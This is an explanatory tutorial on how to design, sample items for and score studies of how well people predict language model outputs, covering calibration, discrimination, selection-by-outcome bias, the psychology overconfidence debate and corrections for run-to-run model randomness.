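# Designing and scoring studies of how well people predict language model outputs

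## What these studies measure and how they are built

A language model is a computer program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that replies to text with text. Researchers in computer science, psychology and economics have begun to measure how well people can predict those replies. They show participants, called forecasters, a set of questions or situations, ask what the model will do with each, and compare the predictions with what the model did. The model they predict is called the target model. Because developers keep changing their products under the same name, this term has to refer to a stated version with stated settings.

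### Why the predictions matter

People who use a language model have to decide which tasks to give it and how closely to check its answers. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) point out that benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, don't capture these decisions. In ordinary use, people ask the questions they believe the model can handle. In the paper's example, one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the second model do well may trust it with all mathematics. If that user then asks it equal numbers of the three kinds of question, a third of the answers will be wrong, while someone who uses the weaker model only for arithmetic will get no wrong answers.

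An experiment supports the link between belief and use. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work through 7,200 trials of grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, with an assistant whose accuracy the researchers had fixed beforehand. Whether people accepted its output depended mainly on how accurate they believed it to be. Because the assistant was scripted, the experiment tests how beliefs affect reliance, but not how accurate people's beliefs about real models are.

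*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) uses a small mathematical model to show how a wrong belief about an AI's choices can harm a user. A user facing a decision can spend attention thinking it through, pick a default without thinking, or let the AI choose. The loss from the AI's choice grows with the square of its distance from what the user wants. A user who expects only half of the AI's real departure from typical human choices therefore expects only a quarter of the real loss, and lets the AI make decisions that were worth thinking about.

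People probably do not base every decision to delegate on a forecast. In an experiment in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), almost nobody said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% of participants then did. The case that forecasts matter is stronger for supervision. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) treats predictability as a precondition of effective human control, because a person who cannot anticipate when outputs will be sound may provide only a false sense of security.

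### Three things that go by the name of prediction

A success forecast is a prediction of whether the target model will answer correctly. *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, 2023) is a public game in which visitors read a question and enter the chance, between 0 and 1, that OpenAI's GPT-4 gets it right. In *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024), participants gave the chance of a correct answer as a percentage, for school mathematics problems.

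An answer prediction is a forecast of which answer, choice or behavior the model will produce, right or wrong. In Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), participants saw a yes/no question with a "robot's" answer, then guessed the robot's answer to an altered version of the question. The researchers told them to predict the robot and to leave aside their own view of the truth. This is a simulatability study, in which forecasters predict a model's outputs, usually with and without an explanation from or about the model. Answer predictions can also cover choices that have no correct answer, where a success forecast would make no sense. For example, a study by He and colleagues asked 300 people how much money an AI chatbot would, on average, wager or give away on a user's behalf.

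A person can pass one of these tests and fail the other on the same question. For example, suppose a forecaster wrongly believes that the answer to a yes/no question is yes, and expects the model to get it right. If the model correctly answers no, the forecaster was right that it would succeed but wrong about which answer it would give.

Some researchers show people the model's answer before asking for a judgment. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed participants a question with the model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. This is closer to checking than to forecasting. Someone who knows the subject can verify the answer, while someone who does not may judge it by how it is written. Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at telling right answers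 from wrong ones. People also use the two skills at different moments, forecasting when they decide whether to ask the model and checking when they decide whether to accept its answer. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of quiz teams that mixed people and AI agents, therefore counts 387 decisions to delegate separately from 1,440 decisions about adopting an AI's suggestion.

Whether a judgment counts as a success forecast depends on whether the participant has seen the output in question, and a paper's terminology is not a reliable guide to this. Biswas and colleagues, for example, use "delegation" for letting an AI's output stand, as opposed to "consultation", where the user takes ideas from the AI but keeps the decision. Dreyfuss and Raux showed participants how ChatGPT had done on one problem before asking again about a different one. The second answer is still a success forecast because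 participants had not seen ChatGPT's output for the new problem.

### The six parts of a study

Each of these studies has a target model, items, graded draws, forecasters, an elicitation method and a score. An item is one prompt or situation that people make a forecast about. A draw is one run of the target model on one item, and grading turns it into an outcome, such as correct or incorrect. Elicitation covers the wording of the question, the form of the reply and any payment for accuracy. The score is the rule that converts forecasts and outcomes into a number. Three experiments, one for each kind of prediction, used the following components.

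| | Dreyfuss and Raux | Hong and Roth | Steyvers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people gave | Success forecast | Answer prediction | Judgment after seeing the answer |
| Target model | ChatGPT 3.5, August 2023 version | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5, PaLM 2, GPT-4o-mini |
| Items | 414 multiple-choice math problems | 50 yes/no questions, each with 7 altered versions | 350 multiple-choice questions for each of two models, 336 trivia questions for the third |
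| Draws and grading | One run per problem; correct if the chosen letter matched the key | The model's own yes or no to the altered question | The model's answer against a reference answer |
| Forecasters | 911 people from the recruitment site Prolific | 28 volunteers | 301 people from Prolific |
| Elicitation | Percent chance, with a bonus for accuracy | Yes or no, plus confidence from 1 to 5 | Probability that the answer is correct |
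| Score | Average forecast, and how it falls as problems get harder for humans | Share of guesses that matched | Calibration error and discrimination |

Even the first row of choices is less simple than it looks. Steyvers and colleagues refer to GPT-4o throughout, but they queried GPT-4o-mini, a separate model. Vafa and colleagues did not tell the people they surveyed which model to consider. Participants in the study by He and colleagues were told only that they were predicting an AI chatbot, and were then paid according to what GPT-4o did. Forecasters in the last two studies therefore had to imagine the chatbot they were predicting.

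Draws matter because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. It builds a reply out of small pieces of text, normally picking each one at random from candidates weighted by probability. This is called sampling. A setting called temperature adjusts those weights. At low temperatures the model nearly always picks the most likely piece, and at high temperatures it picks the others more often. Even a temperature of zero does not make replies fully repeatable, according to the programming site Real Python, and some recent models accept only the default value.

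To see how much the headline result depends on all this, suppose 50 people forecast whether a model will correctly answer questions from a pool of 1,000, and the model gets 900 of them right. The base rate, the share of items with the outcome in question, is 90%. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that all 50 people put the chance of success at 80% on every question.

Researchers can draw different, correct conclusions from the same 50,000 forecasts, depending on how they score them. A researcher who counts any forecast above 50% as a prediction of success will report that people predict the model with 90% accuracy. One who compares the average forecast with the base rate will report that people underestimate the model by 10 points. A third can report that people cannot tell which questions the model will get wrong.

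To get more failures to study, the researcher might instead build the test from all 100 questions the model got wrong and 100 of those it got right. The model and people's estimates of its accuracy are unchanged, but its accuracy on the test drops to 50%, so people who underestimated it by 10 points now overestimate it by 30.

The remaining parts have effects of their own:

- If the developer brings out a version that gets 960 questions right, the underestimate on the full pool grows from 10 points to 16.
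- If the pool includes 100 questions that the model gets right on half its runs, a second run would reverse the outcome on about 50 of them. Grading moves the count too. Dreyfuss and Raux accepted a correct letter whatever the reasoning behind it, and a stricter grader might have passed fewer answers.
- Forecasters who had already seen a few hundred of the model's answers might not say 80% across the board.
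- A form that allowed only "yes" or "no" would have recorded every 80% as a plain yes, and the underestimate would have vanished from the data.

The way a study elicits forecasts can also change them. Dreyfuss and Raux had people solve each problem before forecasting ChatGPT's result, which gave them a fresh sense of how hard the problem is for a human. Their main finding is that people rely on human difficulty when they predict AI performance. Solving the problems first may have strengthened that tendency, though it is unlikely to be the only cause.

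### Calibration and discrimination

Probability forecasts can be good in two separate ways. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. For example, the model should get about 70% of questions right when the forecaster gives each a 70% chance of a correct answer. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to items where the outcome occurs than to items where it does not.

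| Question | Model's answer | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 90% | 70% |
| 2 | Correct | 90% | 60% |
| 3 | Correct | 90% | 65% |
| 4 | Correct | 90% | 55% |
| 5 | Correct | 90% | 60% |
| 6 | Correct | 90% | 50% |
| 7 | Correct | 90% | 60% |
| 8 | Correct | 90% | 70% |
| 9 | Correct | 90% | 60% |
| 10 | Incorrect | 90% | 20% |

A's ten forecasts are perfectly calibrated but do not discriminate at all between the successes and the one failure. B's forecasts are poorly calibrated, averaging 57% when the actual success rate is 90%, but B gave the failure a lower forecast than any of the successes.

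Steyvers and colleagues measure both properties. For calibration, they sort forecasts into bins of similar probability and find the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the share of correct answers. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. With bins ten points wide, it is 0 for A and 0.37 for B. For discrimination, they use the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen incorrect one. B scores 1, the maximum. A should score 0.5, the value for guessing, but only if a tie counts as half. The formula printed in the paper gives no credit for ties and would put A at 0. Round-number forecasts often tie, so anyone applying the formula to them should check how the software handles ties.

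Which property matters more depends on what a person wants to do. A knows to expect about 100 errors in 1,000 answers, which helps in deciding whether to use the model but not which answers to check. If B's ranking held up across the whole pool, B could catch every error by checking the 100 answers with the lowest forecasts. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) makes the same distinction about models' confidence in their own answers. In its example, the confidence signal is well calibrated, but using it to cut the error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding more than half of the valid answers. A single overall score can hide this difference. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, is 0.09 for A and 0.14 for B. Lower is better, so A scores better than B despite being unable to tell the questions apart.

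### From one study to a general claim

Hong and Roth's volunteers guessed GPT-4's answers correctly 61% of the time before they saw any explanation. This is an average over seven ways of altering a question, for which accuracy ranged from 36% to 82%. Steyvers and colleagues found that people tend to overestimate how often a model's answers are right. They chose questions that covered the models' levels of confidence about evenly, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly.

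A finding that people predict a model with 61% accuracy applies beyond the original study only to sets of items that are about as hard to predict. The same volunteers predicting the same GPT-4 would have scored higher if more of the items had been easy alterations. A finding that people overestimate a model is a difference between two averages, people's confidence in the model and the model's accuracy, so both have to hold outside the study. People would have to be about as confident on the questions they ordinarily ask, and the model would have to fail on those questions about as often as it did in the experiment.

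## Choosing the items

How often a model fails in a study depends partly on which questions the researcher chooses. To test whether people can foresee a model's mistakes, the researcher needs examples of mistakes, and a good model doesn't make many. An easy way to find them is to run the model on a large pool of questions and keep those where its answer was surprising. Forecasters will then do badly even if their beliefs about the model are sound, because the researcher has removed most of the cases in which those beliefs were right.

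### Selection by outcome

Suppose a forecaster sees the same pool of 1,000 questions, of which the model gets 900 right, and puts the chance of success at 90% every time. The forecaster is right about the model's overall accuracy but cannot tell which questions it will get wrong. The squared error is 0.01 on each success and 0.81 on each failure, so the Brier score for the whole pool is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09.

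Now suppose the researcher keeps a random 50 of the successes and a random 50 of the failures. The same forecasts score (0.01 + 0.81) / 2 = 0.41. The average forecast is still 90% but the success rate is 50%, so the forecaster looks overconfident by 40 percentage points.

Weighting the items corrects the distortion. The researcher kept one success in 18 and one failure in 2, so each success in the test stands for 18 in the pool and each failure for 2. The weighted Brier score is (50 × 18 × 0.01 + 50 × 2 × 0.81) / 1,000, which is 0.09 again. The weighted success rate is back at 90%, so the predictions no longer look overconfident. Readers can do this calculation themselves only if the paper gives the two sampling rates.

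Selection also changes which forecasters look best. Four people who each give one number for every question would get these Brier scores:

| Forecast on every question | All 1,000 questions | 50 successes and 50 failures | The 100 failures only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| 70% | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.01 |

The person who answers 50% scores best on the balanced test, even though someone who had never heard of the model would give the same answer. If the test includes only failures, the person who is most wrong about the model scores best.

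This kind of selection leaves the AUC, the measure of discrimination, the same on average, because the picking is random within each group and the AUC doesn't depend on how many successes and failures there are.

Choosing questions because the model's results on them were surprising is worse. Suppose 800 questions look easy, forecasters give the model a 95% chance of answering each correctly, and it gets 760 right. Another 200 look hard, forecasters give it a 70% chance on each, and it gets 140 right. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, and their AUC is 0.72. A researcher who collects surprising mistakes will take the 40 failures on easy-looking questions and none of the 60 on hard-looking ones. If the test consists of those 40 failures and 40 successes picked at random, the average forecast is 93% against a success rate of 50%, and the AUC drops to 0.42, which is worse than guessing.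 Reweighting can't correct this, because the failures on hard-looking questions had no chance of being selected.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Economists and weather forecasters have the same problem, because the public tends to judge them after a crash or a storm. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates it with a simulation of 10,000 values. Each value is the sum of a part that an ideal forecaster can see and a larger part that nobody can. The ideal forecaster predicts the visible part. An "extremist" always adds 2.5 to the ideal forecast, which is a large error for values that mostly lie between −2 and 2. Over all the cases, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the ideal forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. On the largest 5% of values, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 compared with 2.12 for the ideal forecaster.

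The general result behind this concerns proper scoring rules, which are scores whose expected value is best when forecasters report the probability they believe. The Brier score is one. If a researcher multiplies such a score by a weight that depends on the outcome, it stops being proper, and the best report becomes proportional to the weight times the true probability. For a success forecast with true chance p, weight a on successes and weight b on failures, the report that gets the best expected score is

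q = a × p / (a × p + b × (1 − p)).

Keeping some questions and dropping others has the same effect as weighting them. In the balanced test above, a is 1/18 and b is 1/2. If the model has a 90% chance of success on a question, the best forecast is then 50%. For a 60% chance the best forecast is 14%, and for a 99% chance it is 92%. To do well on this test, a forecaster has to know the researcher's selection rule as well as the model.

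Ordinary summaries can contain the same mistake. A paper might report, as a failure of judgment, that people gave an average forecast of 90% to the questions the model got wrong. But the forecaster who says 90% for every question also gives 90% to those questions, and is right about the model's overall accuracy. Lerch and colleagues therefore advise against any grouping by outcome. Grouping by forecast is safe. If the model got 70% of all the questions on which people said 90% right, those people were overconfident.

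Researchers can also legitimately restrict a study by something known in advance, such as the subject of the question. If people give the model a 90% chance of being right on every question, and it gets only 70% of legal questions right, a study of legal questions will find that people are overconfident by 20 points. That finding is true of legal questions and is misleading only if the paper presents it as true of the model in general.

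In the simulation, the ideal forecaster still scored best on extreme values when the unpredictable part of the outcome was small. Choosing items by their outcomes therefore does the most harm when outcomes are hard to predict. A language model's mistakes may well be hard to predict, and researchers run these studies partly to find out whether they are.

Lerch and colleagues also discuss proper scores that put extra weight on extreme values. These can help with predictions of quantities, such as how much money a chatbot will wager. They add nothing for a yes/no outcome, which has no range of values to emphasize. The version related to the Brier score, for example, becomes the Brier score times a constant.

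### The dispute over quiz questions

In the 1990s, psychologists debated how much the choice of quiz questions contributed to the finding that people appear overconfident. In the standard experiment, people answer two-choice questions and say how sure they are, from 50% to 100%. Their average confidence usually exceeds the share they get right, and many psychologists took this as evidence of a flaw in human judgment.

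Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, attributed people's poor calibration on quizzes to how the questions are chosen. In their theory, a person who doesn't know which of two German cities is larger looks for a cue, such as whether a city has a team in the top football league. Among pairs of large West German cities where only one had such a team, that city was the larger one 91% of the time. Someone who follows the cue and claims 91% confidence will be well calibrated on such pairs if they are drawn at random. But quiz writers favor questions on which the usual cues fail. In the paper's example, almost everyone wrongly says that New York is farther north than Rome.

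They tested this on 80 students in Konstanz. On 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, the students were 66.7% confident on average and got 52.9% right. The researchers then drew 25 cities at random from the 65 in West Germany with more than 100,000 inhabitants, and asked which was larger in each of the 300 possible pairs. On these questions, the students were 70.8% confident on average and got 71.7% right. Warning students about overconfidence beforehand made no difference to their confidence, and offering a prize raised it slightly.

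Cities and general knowledge are different subjects, so Gigerenzer and colleagues also picked 50 of the city questions to match the quiz questions in how many students had answered correctly, and the overconfidence came back. Because the people and the subject matter stayed the same, this shows that deliberately selecting questions by outcome can produce the effect, but not how much of the effect in other experiments came from selection. Peter Juslin made a similar case in 1994 against what he called "informal experimenter-guided selection of almanac items".

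In the main reply, *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments* (1996), Brenner, Koehler and colleagues accepted that picking surprising questions can create spurious overconfidence, but denied that random sampling removes overconfidence. They cited a 1992 experiment in which Griffin and Tversky drew pairs of American states at random and asked which had more people. Average confidence was 75% and accuracy was 68%. They also cited a summary of about 25 sets of randomly sampled questions. People were well calibrated on average across all the sets, but they were overconfident by an average of 7 points in the five sets with accuracy of 65% or less, and underconfident by 5 points in the four with accuracy above 78%. On this view, quiz questions produce overconfidence because they are hard.

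Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, had enough data to separate difficulty from selection. They collected 95 results from selected questions and 35 from random samples:

| | Selected questions | Random samples |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 73% | 73% |
| Share correct | 64% | 72% |
| Overconfidence | 9 points | 1 point |
| Overconfidence in hard sets with 65% correct | 10 points | 5 points |

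People were equally confident in both kinds of study, and only their accuracy differed. We would expect this if people judged each question by what usually works and the researchers had picked questions where it doesn't. When sets of equal difficulty are compared, half the gap remains under random sampling. The studies also differed in other ways, so the table is not proof that selection caused the difference.

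Part of what remains is regression to the mean. Someone who is 90% sure may write 100% one time and 80% another. The answers marked 100% then include many overstatements and no understatements, so fewer than 100% of them will be right, even if the underlying beliefs are perfectly calibrated. Sorting sets of questions by accuracy has a similar effect, because the sets with the lowest accuracy are partly those where people had bad luck. In 17 of their own random samples, Juslin and colleagues found that overconfidence rose by 6.3 points for every 10-point fall in accuracy. After they corrected for errors at the ends of the scale and for accuracy being part of both measures compared, the rise was 2 points, which they could not distinguish from zero.

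Some of the overconfidence is probably real. Budescu, Wallsten and Au (1997) compared new data with a model of people who are perfectly calibrated but state their beliefs with random error, and found more overconfidence than the error could explain. Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999), in *Overconfidence*, also found an overall bias after separating out the statistical effects. The bias was small for two-choice questions and pronounced when people gave a range meant to contain the true value. It varied between subject areas but not with difficulty.

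All this work concerns people's confidence in their own answers, whereas a success forecast concerns somebody else's. An experiment by Brenner and colleagues is closer to a success forecast. They showed 39 Stanford students personality profiles of fellow students. About half of the 39 predicted how one student with a given profile had answered questions such as "Do you enjoy gambling?", and said how sure they were. The rest predicted which answer most students with that profile had given, and what percentage had given it. The two groups' judgments were almost the same. If those percentages are counted as confidence, average confidence across both groups was 72.1% and accuracy was 59.6%. However, the researchers chose the questions to cover a wide range of activities and did not sample them from a population, so the gap of 12.5 points has the same weakness as those from the older quizzes.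 If a study of language models uses hand-picked questions and finds people 10 points overconfident, its result is about the same as what psychologists get from hand-picked quizzes.

### Ways of choosing items

Random sampling requires a population to sample from. Brenner and colleagues thought this was the weak point of the idea, because it is unclear which questions make up an area of knowledge. In the two-step definition used by Juslin and colleagues, the researcher first names a population, such as all German cities above a certain size, and then draws from it at random. This at least makes the choice of population explicit.

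For language models, the population could be the questions in an exam archive, or the requests that a company's staff sent to an assistant in one month. Even with a definite log of requests, the success rate depends on whether the sample weights every request equally or every kind of task equally. Suppose 8,000 of 10,000 requests ask the model to polish an email, which it does acceptably 99% of the time. The other 2,000 fall into 20 other kinds of task, and it succeeds 70% of the time on each. A random sample of requests will have a success rate of about 93%, while a sample with equal numbers from each of the 21 kinds of task will have a rate of about 71%. The first figure is what users encounter in a typical month, and the second is closer to what a manager needs when deciding which kinds of task to hand over.

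Where no log exists, researchers can sample moments instead of documents. Hoffrage and Hertwig describe a study of how people judge the size of objects, published in 1944, in which the psychologist Egon Brunswik had a student interrupted at random intervals during her day, on the street, in the laboratory and at home. Each time, she said which length or distance she had noticed most at that moment. Researchers could interrupt language model users just before they send a request and ask them to predict the output. This would be laborious, but the items would be requests that people really make.

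Simple random sampling is the safest procedure once there is a population. It protects against biases that nobody has thought of, and the results need no correction. However, a random sample of 100 questions from the pool above will contain only about ten failures, which is very few for judging whether people can tell failures from successes.

In stratified sampling, the researcher divides the pool into groups, called strata, samples them at different rates, and weights each item by the number of pool items it stands for. For example, 50 successes with a weight of 18 and 50 failures with a weight of 2 can represent a pool of 900 successes and 100 failures. One drawback is extra noise. If the forecaster mistakenly enters 20% for a single success, the weighted Brier score changes by 0.011, compared with 0.006 in a simple random sample of 100.

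A more serious problem is that weighting cannot undo the effect of a stratified sample on participants' forecasts. If participants learn after each question whether the model was right, they will notice that it fails half the time. Someone who sensibly responds by forecasting 50% on every question will get a weighted Brier score of 0.25 and look far worse than a participant who noticed nothing. A researcher who stratifies by outcome should therefore withhold feedback until the end and tell participants which population their forecasts are meant for.

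Stratifying by something that forecasters can see is often better. From the pool with 800 easy-looking and 200 hard-looking questions, the researcher could draw 50 of each, with weights of 16 and 4. The test would then contain 17.5 failures on average, compared with ten in a simple random sample of 100. Forecasts of 95% on the easy-looking questions and 70% on the hard-looking ones would still be correct, because the researcher didn't use the outcomes to choose the questions. Even without weights, the average forecast and the expected success rate would both be 82.5%.

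If random sampling is impossible, researchers can at least fix the list of items before they run the model, which prevents them from selecting items directly by outcome. Publishing a dated copy of the list lets others check this. The list also has to stay fixed after the run. If graders later drop questions whose answers they find ambiguous, they are likely to look harder at answers marked wrong than at those marked right, so the choice of items will again depend on the outcome.

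Another option is to have people write new items without seeing the model's outputs. These items cannot have been in the model's training data. But hiding the outputs does little to prevent trick questions. Quiz writers could tell, without seeing anyone's answers, that the question about Rome and New York would catch people out. Similarly, someone who has read that language models miscount the letters in a word can fill a test with such questions without running a model. Asking writers for questions they would actually ask, rather than questions that would test the model, should help somewhat.

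Forecasters make their own assumptions about how researchers choose items. Gigerenzer and colleagues compare them to a wine expert whose friend likes to serve untypical bottles. The expert can be confident about each glass and still expect a poor score for the evening. On the randomly drawn city questions, the students in their study had accurate confidence question by question, but they underestimated how many of the last 50 they had got right by about nine, apparently because they assumed that a quiz would be tricky. Participants asked "how many of these 50 will the model get right?" may be similarly suspicious, so researchers should tell them how they drew the items.

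Researchers interested in failures can add a set of hard cases and report its results separately. The random sample then supports statements about the model in general, and the hard set shows what people expect where the model is weak. If researchers found the hard cases by running the model, they should score the forecasts against a new run, because some of the original failures will have happened by chance.

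### When difficult items are the right choice

Some studies don't need the model's usual failure rate. A researcher may want to know whether engineers predict a model better than teachers do, or whether one kind of explanation helps more than another. Both groups see the same items, and questions that everyone gets right with 99% confidence don't help distinguish the groups. Using difficult items makes the comparison more sensitive and takes fewer items than a random sample with the same number of informative cases.

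Comparing two groups on the same items can still mislead if the researcher selected those items by outcome. Suppose people without an explanation give the model a 90% chance of success on every question, while people who read one become more doubtful and say 70%. The explanation improves the Brier score from 0.41 to 0.29 on a balanced test, where the model fails half the questions, but worsens it from 0.09 to 0.13 on the full pool, where the model fails a tenth. The explanation doesn't help people tell which questions the model will fail, and looks useful only because the test overrepresents failures.

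Researchers can avoid this problem in two ways. They can choose the difficult items by a rule that doesn't use the target model's outputs, such as picking questions that human experts find hard. Or they can compare the groups by AUC, which would be 0.5 with and without the explanation in this example, provided that the failures are a random selection of all failures. With either method, they should not quote either group's score as a measure of how well people predict the model.

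### Selection that is harder to notice

Some researchers, including Steyvers and colleagues, choose equal numbers of questions at each level of the model's confidence. Suppose the model is highly confident on 900 questions and gets 855 right, and has low confidence on 100 and gets 45 right. Its success rate is 90% in the full pool but 70% in a test with equal numbers from both groups. A forecaster who predicts 90% for every question would look 20 points overconfident on that test, even though the researchers ignored correctness when choosing the questions. The design also makes forecasters look better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Someone who could always tell from the wording whether the model was confident would have an AUC of 0.75 in the pool and 0.80 in the test. Weighting the questions by each group's share of the pool can correct both figures, if the paper reports the group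 sizes.

Benchmark makers often remove questions that current models answer correctly, so that the test stays hard for a while. If the target model was among those used for filtering, this is selection by outcome. If the makers used an older model, the effect is weaker but can still be large. Suppose the older model failed on 200 of the 1,000 questions, and that 80 of the new model's 100 failures are among them. The new model then gets 60% right on the filtered set, compared with 90% in the full pool. Forecasters can allow for this only if they know that an older model failed on every question in the set.

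Edited questions, such as Hong and Roth's, raise a similar problem for answer predictions. The simplest prediction is that the model's answer will stay the same after the edit. If ordinary rewording changes the answer 20% of the time, this prediction is right 80% of the time. If the researcher keeps equal numbers of changed and unchanged answers, its accuracy falls to 50%, and an explanation that merely makes people expect more changes will seem to help. Even when the researcher chooses the edits in advance, the result depends partly on the mix of edits, and users may rarely make such edits themselves. Results for each type of edit are therefore more useful than an average across all types.

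### Signs of selection

A reader can often detect selection from the published paper, even if its authors don't mention it:

- The model's success rate in the study is far below its rate on the source the questions came from. Whether the visitors to a game like Carlini's look overconfident, for instance, depends on how the game's success rate compares with GPT-4's rate on the questions that people normally ask it.
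- Exactly half the answers are correct, or the numbers are equal in every category. Random samples seldom come out so even.
- The authors call the items "interesting", "challenging" or "diverse" but give no rule by which someone else could have picked them.
- The paper gives the number of items used but not the number considered, or it mentions exclusions without a date or a reason.
- The items come from a benchmark, and the paper doesn't mention which models its makers used to filter the questions.
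- Forecasters score worse than someone who says 50% every time. People can be that wrong about a model, but an excess of failures is a common alternative explanation.
- Average confidence is about the same as in studies with random samples, and only the model's success rate is lower. Juslin and colleagues found this pattern in the quiz experiments.
- The authors sampled some groups more heavily than others but report only unweighted averages. If they give the group sizes, a reader can recalculate the result.

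## Measuring a model whose answers vary from run to run

Suppose a model answers a question correctly on 70% of its runs. A researcher who runs it once will record either "correct" or "incorrect", and a second run would give the opposite result 42% of the time. A forecast of 70% is exactly right, but when scored against a single run it will appear either 30 points too low or 70 points too high. Scoring forecasts against one run per question therefore counts some of the model's random variation as forecasting error.

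### Separating the forecaster's error from the model's randomness

The Brier score lets a researcher put a number on each. Call the forecast f and the item success rate p. The model succeeds with probability p, which gives a score of (1 − f)², and fails with probability 1 − p, which gives a score of f². The expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = f² − 2pf + p = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term (f − p)² is the forecaster's error, which is zero when the forecast equals the item success rate. The term p(1 − p) doesn't contain the forecast. It comes from randomness in the model, which nobody can predict.

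When the probability p that the model answers "yes" is 0.7, a perfect forecaster says 70% and has an expected Brier score of 0.21. Someone who says either 90% or 50% has an expected score of 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.25. If the form allows only "yes" or "no", the best policy is to always say yes, which is right 70% of the time. Someone who imitates the model by saying yes on seven runs out of ten will be right only 58% of the time.

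A score of 0.21 can therefore reflect perfect knowledge or very little. Suppose two models each get about 700 of 1,000 questions right. One has a 70% chance of success on every question, while the other gets the same 700 right every time. A forecast of 70% on every question scores 0.21 for both models. No forecaster could expect to do better on the first model, but one who knew which questions the second model gets right would score 0 on it. Telling the two models apart requires repeated runs, because the results of a single run look the same.

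Published breakdowns of the Brier score usually don't isolate the model's randomness either. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), for example, applies the same algebra to groups of equal forecasts instead of single items. If the model is right on 70% of the questions where people said 70%, the second term is again 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, but it now combines the model's randomness with the forecasters' inability to tell those questions apart.

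The size of the random part depends on the model and the questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the variance of test results into differences between questions and differences between runs on the same question. Wang found that the questions' success rates roughly follow a U-shaped curve, with most near 0% or 100%. The curve is a beta distribution whose two parameters are the model's average success rate and average failure rate, which makes the two parts of the variance equal. If a model is right 90% of the time, forecasting 90% on every question scores 0.09, and a forecaster who knew each question's success rate would score 0.045. However, Wang fitted the curve to pooled runs from several models of similar accuracy. Pooling makes the answers to a question look more variable than those of any one model, so the random part is probably less than half for a single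 model.

### The highest attainable accuracy

When forecasters can only say yes or no, the best guess on each item is whichever outcome is more common. It is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. The average of these values over all items is the highest accuracy that anyone can expect to reach. For a pool of 1,000 questions on which a model averages 900 correct answers, the calculation might look like this:

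| Questions | Item success rate | Best guess | Expected correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 100% | Success | 800 |
| 100 | 70% | Success | 70 |
| 100 | 30% | Failure | 70 |
| 1,000 | 90% on average | | 940 |

Even with perfect knowledge of the model, a forecaster could reach a ceiling of only 94% accuracy, while always predicting success gives 90%. Forecasters who are right 92% of the time have therefore achieved half of the possible improvement over always predicting success, which comparing 92% with 100% would obscure. When a question has more than two possible answers, the ceiling is the share of runs that give the model's most common answer, averaged across questions.

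Researchers have to estimate each item's success rate from draws, which makes the ceiling look too high. With one draw per item, every observed rate is 0% or 100%, so the ceiling appears to be 100% whatever the model does. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) analyze the same problem for binary classification in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*. They prove that the estimated minimum error is too low on average, and that the bias shrinks quickly with more draws except on items near 50%. With ten draws, an item with a true rate of 70% contributes about 71% to the estimated ceiling, while an item with a true rate of 50% contributes 62%.

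A researcher can get a second estimate by splitting the draws in half, picking the more common outcome in one half, and checking how often it occurs in the other. This estimate errs in the opposite direction, because the outcome picked from the first half is sometimes the less likely one. With two halves of five draws, the 70% item contributes 63% and the 50% item contributes exactly 50%. On average, the true ceiling lies between the two estimates.

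### Scoring against several draws

With k draws on each item, a researcher can remove most of the model's randomness from the score and correct for the rest:

1. Run the model k times on the item, in separate conversations, and calculate the observed rate r.
2. Calculate (f − r)², the squared difference between the forecast and the observed rate.
3. Subtract r(1 − r) / (k − 1).
4. Average the results over all items.

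Step 3 corrects for the sampling error in r. The variance of r around the true rate p is p(1 − p) / k, so (f − r)² is too large by that amount on average. r(1 − r) / (k − 1) is an unbiased estimate of this variance.

Suppose a forecaster says 90% and the model succeeds on 7 of 10 draws. The squared difference is 0.2² = 0.04, the correction is 0.7 × 0.3 / 9 = 0.023, and the estimated forecasting error is 0.04 − 0.023 = 0.017. The ordinary Brier score, averaged over the ten draws, is 0.25. The remaining 0.233 is the estimate of the model's randomness.

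If the forecaster had said 80%, the squared difference would be 0.01 and the corrected error would be −0.013. A negative error makes no sense for a single item, but the researcher should leave it in, because rounding negative values up to zero would make the average too high.

The correction matters even when it looks small, because the bias affects every item in the same direction and doesn't shrink as the study adds items. Wang shows this with real data, using five draws on each question to estimate how far pairs of models differ in which mathematics questions are hard for them. Without a correction of this kind, the estimates were typically off by 70%, even with 2,000 questions. The formula requires at least two draws per item. With k = 1 it divides by zero, because one outcome contains no information about how much the outcomes vary.

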